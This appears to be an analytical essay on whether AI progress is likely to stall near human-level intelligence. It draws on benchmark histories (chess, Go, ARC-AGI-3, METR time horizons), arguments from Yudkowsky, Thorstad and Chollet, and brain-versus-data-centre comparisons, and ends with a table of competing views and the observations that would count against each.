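The threshold claim matters mainly for how far AI could surpass humans in quality of thought. If humans are only just past the threshold, we have another reason to suspect that better judgement than theirs is possible. Someone who rejects the claim has less reason to expect AI to have ideas that no person could have had.

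### Where people fall on the scale

Yudkowsky wrote in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that in everyday life people picture a scale of intelligence that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. He proposed a longer scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, and put the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point on it because all humans have nearly the same brain design. Sexual reproduction mixes genes in every generation, so a complicated organ works reliably only if almost everyone has the genes for its main parts.

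If the scale is right, an AI that improves steadily should take a long time to reach the level of the least able human and then pass the most able one soon after. AI Impacts tested this by looking at how long programs took to cross the human range in particular tasks.

| Task | Start of the range | End of the range | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 50 years |
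| Draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game of strategy) | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising images | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Image recognition fits Yudkowsky's prediction, but board games don't. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs needed over 14 years to match an untrained person at sorting photographs into categories, and only 3 more to match a trained one. In Go, programs took no more than 19 years to get from the first attempt to beginner level, but more than 30 to get from beginner to superhuman, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). AI Impacts found that crossing the human range took even longer in chess, and about as long in draughts as in Go.

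Chess programs took 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman, and computers became much faster in that time. If the computing power available to the programs doubled every two years, it grew by a factor of about 33 million, so the human range in chess is very wide when measured by computing power.

But the difference between a chess beginner and a grandmaster is mostly practice, so the figures compare people with very different amounts of training, while Yudkowsky's scale compares brains. The figures also come from specialised programs, which don't have to be intelligent in any other way. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a follow-up to the AI Impacts question, adds that researchers tested some programs only against experts, which makes it hard to tell when those programs passed everyone else.

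It is also unclear whether the scale measures design or ability. Einstein's brain differed little in design from an average one, but he achieved far more in physics. If small differences in design can have such large effects, a modest improvement might be enough to build a machine more able than Einstein. The range of human ability would also be wide, so AI could spend years passing through it, even if it didn't stop there.

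### A puzzle test that went from 0.4 to 81 percent

Newer AI systems are much more general than a chess program, so they should be a better test of whether progress slows at the human level. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar. The games have no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People solved all of them without preparation.

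A system scores well only if it solves games without wasting moves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needs 10 actions and an AI needs 20, the AI scores 25 percent. An AI that needs only 5 scores 100 percent, because the formula caps the score there.

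| When | Model and developer | Score with the same setup for every model | Score with a setup adapted to the developer's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.37% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | |

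The setups in the last two columns differ mostly in what the model can remember. In the common setup, a model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI had found in July that memory had the same effect on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model got past the first level in the official setup, but Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning (OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)).

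The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an even larger gap, scoring 49.8 percent in the common setup and 97.5 percent in the adapted one. Some of what looks like a lack of intelligence can therefore be the result of a poor memory setup.

Training on similar puzzles may explain part of the rise. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the test became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and did worse when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). These results are a reason not to treat the scores as a measure of general learning ability, though they don't prove that Anthropic trained on such puzzles.

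Because the score is capped, the test is a poor measure of how far AI could surpass humans. A system that scores 100 percent could be slightly better than a good human player or much better. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, so the human level was not a limit in these games. But the shortest solution limits how many actions a system can save. If that solution takes eight moves and a person needs ten, even a perfect player can save only two.

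### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a measure without a fixed maximum. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the horizons of leading models had been doubling every four months.

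By May 2026, those models could do most of METR's tasks. METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

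*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results after allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Successive doublings may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

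In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google that suggests AI can complete only far shorter tasks at work than benchmarks indicate. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy problems with a clear right answer. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks in OpenAI's own work that AI could complete with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

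Even a very long time horizon wouldn't show that a machine thinks better than people do, because the machine might still be working like a very persistent human engineer. METR measures tasks by how long people take to do them, so it can only use tasks that people can do. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 28 months, and to a career of 80,000 hours in about 49. No single person could finish longer tasks, so METR couldn't time them.

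### Whether progress stops at the human level

In games, AI has kept improving past the human level. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. A year later its successor AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games, won 100 games to 0 against the version that beat Lee.

In draughts, the best human players were already close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley, the strongest of them, lost fewer than ten games in more than 40 years. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so no machine can beat a perfect player. In Go, by contrast, the best players turned out to have much left to learn. If the room for improvement differs this much between two board games, there is little reason to expect it to be the same across science, politics and engineering.

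AI systems that start by learning to predict human writing may not stop at the human level, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for correct results. A program can check whether code runs or a proof is valid, so no person has to show the system how to write either one. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks.

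Progress is slower on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Human judgement may be hard to surpass, or developers may not yet have a good way to reward better judgement. In the second case, models could remain around the human level for years in some fields even though much better judgement is possible.

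AI abilities are also uneven in ways unrelated to how hard tasks are for humans. In November 2026, a benchmark tested nine leading models on controlling a simulated humanoid robot. The best one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71 out of 100 and could play a toy piano, but none of the nine put any laundry into the washing machine (Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, better control software cut the time for a task from 16.6 minutes to 4 with the same model.

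This unevenness makes it hard to place an AI on Yudkowsky's scale. Psychologists call the common factor in people's scores on different mental tests *g*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson relayed to the psychologist Steven Pinker the question of whether *g* would still mean something far above the highest human level. A single number already describes very little about machines that can prove theorems but can't load a washing machine. Results from 2026 are therefore good evidence that machines can surpass people at many tasks, but weak evidence about how far a more general intelligence could go.

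### Improvements that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the remaining ones are deeper and warier. For example, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s.

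Thorstad's closest comparison to AI is computer chips. Their capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research as at the start. Over about 21 doublings, that works out to roughly 15 percent more research each time. Thorstad points out that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when repeated over many rounds of self-improvement.

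The same figures can support the opposite conclusion about headroom. Although ideas became harder to find, chips improved about two millionfold in those 43 years because companies kept spending more on research. An AI company could do the same by running more AI researchers. Harder discoveries can make AI progress slower and more expensive, but they don't set a limit on how capable AI can become.

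Thorstad is mainly concerned with speed. He notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. That would be too slow for the sudden explosion he criticises, but it would still leave machines far beyond people, assuming it makes sense to speak of multiplying intelligence.

He also expects bottlenecks. Suppose a fraction *p* of the work on some project becomes *k* times as fast and the rest doesn't change. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

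1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

If nine tenths of the work takes no time at all, the project is only ten times as fast.

METR spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic and published its report on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express summarises the report in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI and found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

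That is a problem for anyone who expects progress to slow as soon as AI approaches the human level. But employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that estimate were accurate and had applied all year, the formula would give a 1.9-fold speedup only if AI helped with about half the work. The calculation is rough, because people tend to overestimate such gains and the employees had weaker models for most of the year. But it shows that large gains for individual researchers can turn into a much smaller gain for the company, as Thorstad would expect.

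### A limit on learning from experience

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has a different reason to doubt that intelligence can keep rising. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, to allow comparisons between machines and people. A system that needs less experience to learn the same thing is more intelligent under this definition.

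An efficiency can't rise forever. In a later post, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is almost perfectly round. Towell quotes and disputes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, and takes Chollet to mean that people are already close to the limit. If people extracted 80 percent of what there is to learn from an experience, a perfect learner would need only 20 percent fewer examples.

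Some tasks limit how well any intelligence can do. To identify one object among a million with yes-or-no questions, even a perfect player needs about 20 on average, because each answer at best halves the possibilities. Someone who needs 25 is close to the best possible. But nobody has shown that people are this close to the limit when they learn physics or a language, and some people learn both much faster than others.

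GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than most people on ARC-AGI-3, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the score doesn't count what a system learned beforehand. A person who read for eight hours a day for 20 years would get through about a billion words, while leading language models train on trillions. By Chollet's measure, the models are still much less efficient at learning than people.

They can still write software and prove theorems, so learning inefficiently doesn't necessarily limit what a system can learn to do. A poor learner with a thousand times as much experience can end up knowing more than a good one. Towell reports that Chollet thinks people can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as perfect recall, from notebooks, databases and other tools.

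Towell replies that notes don't enlarge working memory, and gives the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold. A protein's final shape depends on how hundreds or thousands of units in its chain affect each other, and people had failed for decades to find a general way to predict it. Protein folding is a good example of a problem that doesn't divide into parts small enough for human working memory. However, AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that people had worked out in laboratories, so it needed a great deal of human experience.

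On the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging how general a mind is by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows. They agree with Chollet on this point.

### Data, experiments and impossible problems

A machine that learns mainly from people will run short of good examples once it has read most of what people have written. After that, it has to get new information from problems whose answers it can check or from the world itself. It can generate new mathematics problems without end, but to learn more about medicine it needs data from patients.

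Experiments can take a long time however fast the experimenter thinks. If a project needs eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for results, a machine that thinks a million times faster would still take two years, which is only a fivefold speedup. Better thinking could help more than faster thinking, because a researcher with better ideas may need fewer experiments. But some waiting can't be avoided. To find out whether a treatment still works after ten years, someone has to follow patients for ten years or find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

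Other problems have so many possible answers that speed barely helps. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to choose from. A computer that could check them all in an hour would need to be over 200,000 times as fast to check every route through 24 cities in the same time, and 5 million times as fast for 25.

This would severely limit intelligence only if solving the problem required checking every route. In 2006, researchers found a tour of 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest, using methods that ruled out huge numbers of routes at once. Many problems that seem to require impossible amounts of computation have structure that a better idea could use to make them manageable, and nobody knows how many such ideas people have missed.

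Greater intelligence helps less with predicting chaotic systems. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, even for a superintelligent forecaster. If many problems are like this, they would limit what a machine could achieve, even if it thought far better than any person.

### Brains and data centres

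In a 2025 interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, compared a brain with a data centre to argue that human intelligence can't be the upper limit. A data centre can weigh millions of pounds and use 200 megawatts, while a brain weighs a few pounds and uses 20 watts. The data centre's signals switch ten billion times a second instead of perhaps a hundred, and travel at close to the speed of light instead of about 30 metres a second. Each of these figures is about a million to a hundred million times higher for the data centre.

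A data centre can also be much larger than a brain without its parts taking longer to communicate. A signal moving at 30 metres a second takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres across a brain. Light in a glass fibre travels 300 metres in about 1.5 microseconds, so a signal can cross a data centre of that size some 3,000 times faster than one crosses the brain, even though the distance is 2,000 times greater.

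This comparison shows that hardware won't limit machines to human-level intelligence, but not how much intelligence the extra hardware adds. Elephants and whales have larger brains than people but aren't more intelligent. In 2026 developers already had data centres of this kind, and the models they ran were still worse than people at some kinds of judgement. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, and a millionfold increase is only about 20 doublings. That could still be an enormous gain, since people and chimpanzees differ by less than two doublings in brain volume, but intelligence may not scale the same way in brains and AI models.

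*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, combines the hardware argument with the evolutionary one. It argues that machines, besides having advantages in speed, copying and memory, could also think better, because natural selection built human minds under tight restrictions and had only begun to produce general intelligence when civilization took off. The case for better thinking is more speculative than the rest, since it depends on better brains continuing to bring gains well past the human level. Hominid history is compatible with that but doesn't show it.

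The main views of the threshold therefore lead to different expectations about AI, and future results could count against each of them.

| View of the threshold or of human ability | Expected ceiling for AI | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are barely past the threshold, and intelligence comes in degrees (Yudkowsky, Bostrom) | Far above humans in the quality of thought as well as in speed | Systems with much more computation and good feedback keep levelling off near the best humans in many unrelated fields |
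| Humans are already universal explainers (Deutsch) | No ideas that people could never understand, but much greater speed and memory | A machine makes correct predictions from a theory that able people still can't grasp after years of study with every available aid |
| Culture made the decisive difference (Henrich, Vinding) | Modest for one machine, very high for groups that share skills | A single system that learned little from people or other machines far exceeds every person in many fields |
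| Humans learn almost as efficiently as possible (Chollet, as Towell reads him) | Slightly better learning, with large gains from speed, memory and experience | A machine learns many unfamiliar skills from much less experience than the best human learners need, counting its training |
| Intelligence is a collection of specialised skills (Tooby, LeCun) | Very high in some fields and low in others | One system learns new tasks in unrelated fields better than specialised systems with the same resources |
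| Each improvement is harder to find than the last (Thorstad) | No fixed ceiling, but a slow and expensive climb | Progress keeps accelerating for many years without a matching increase in research effort or computation |
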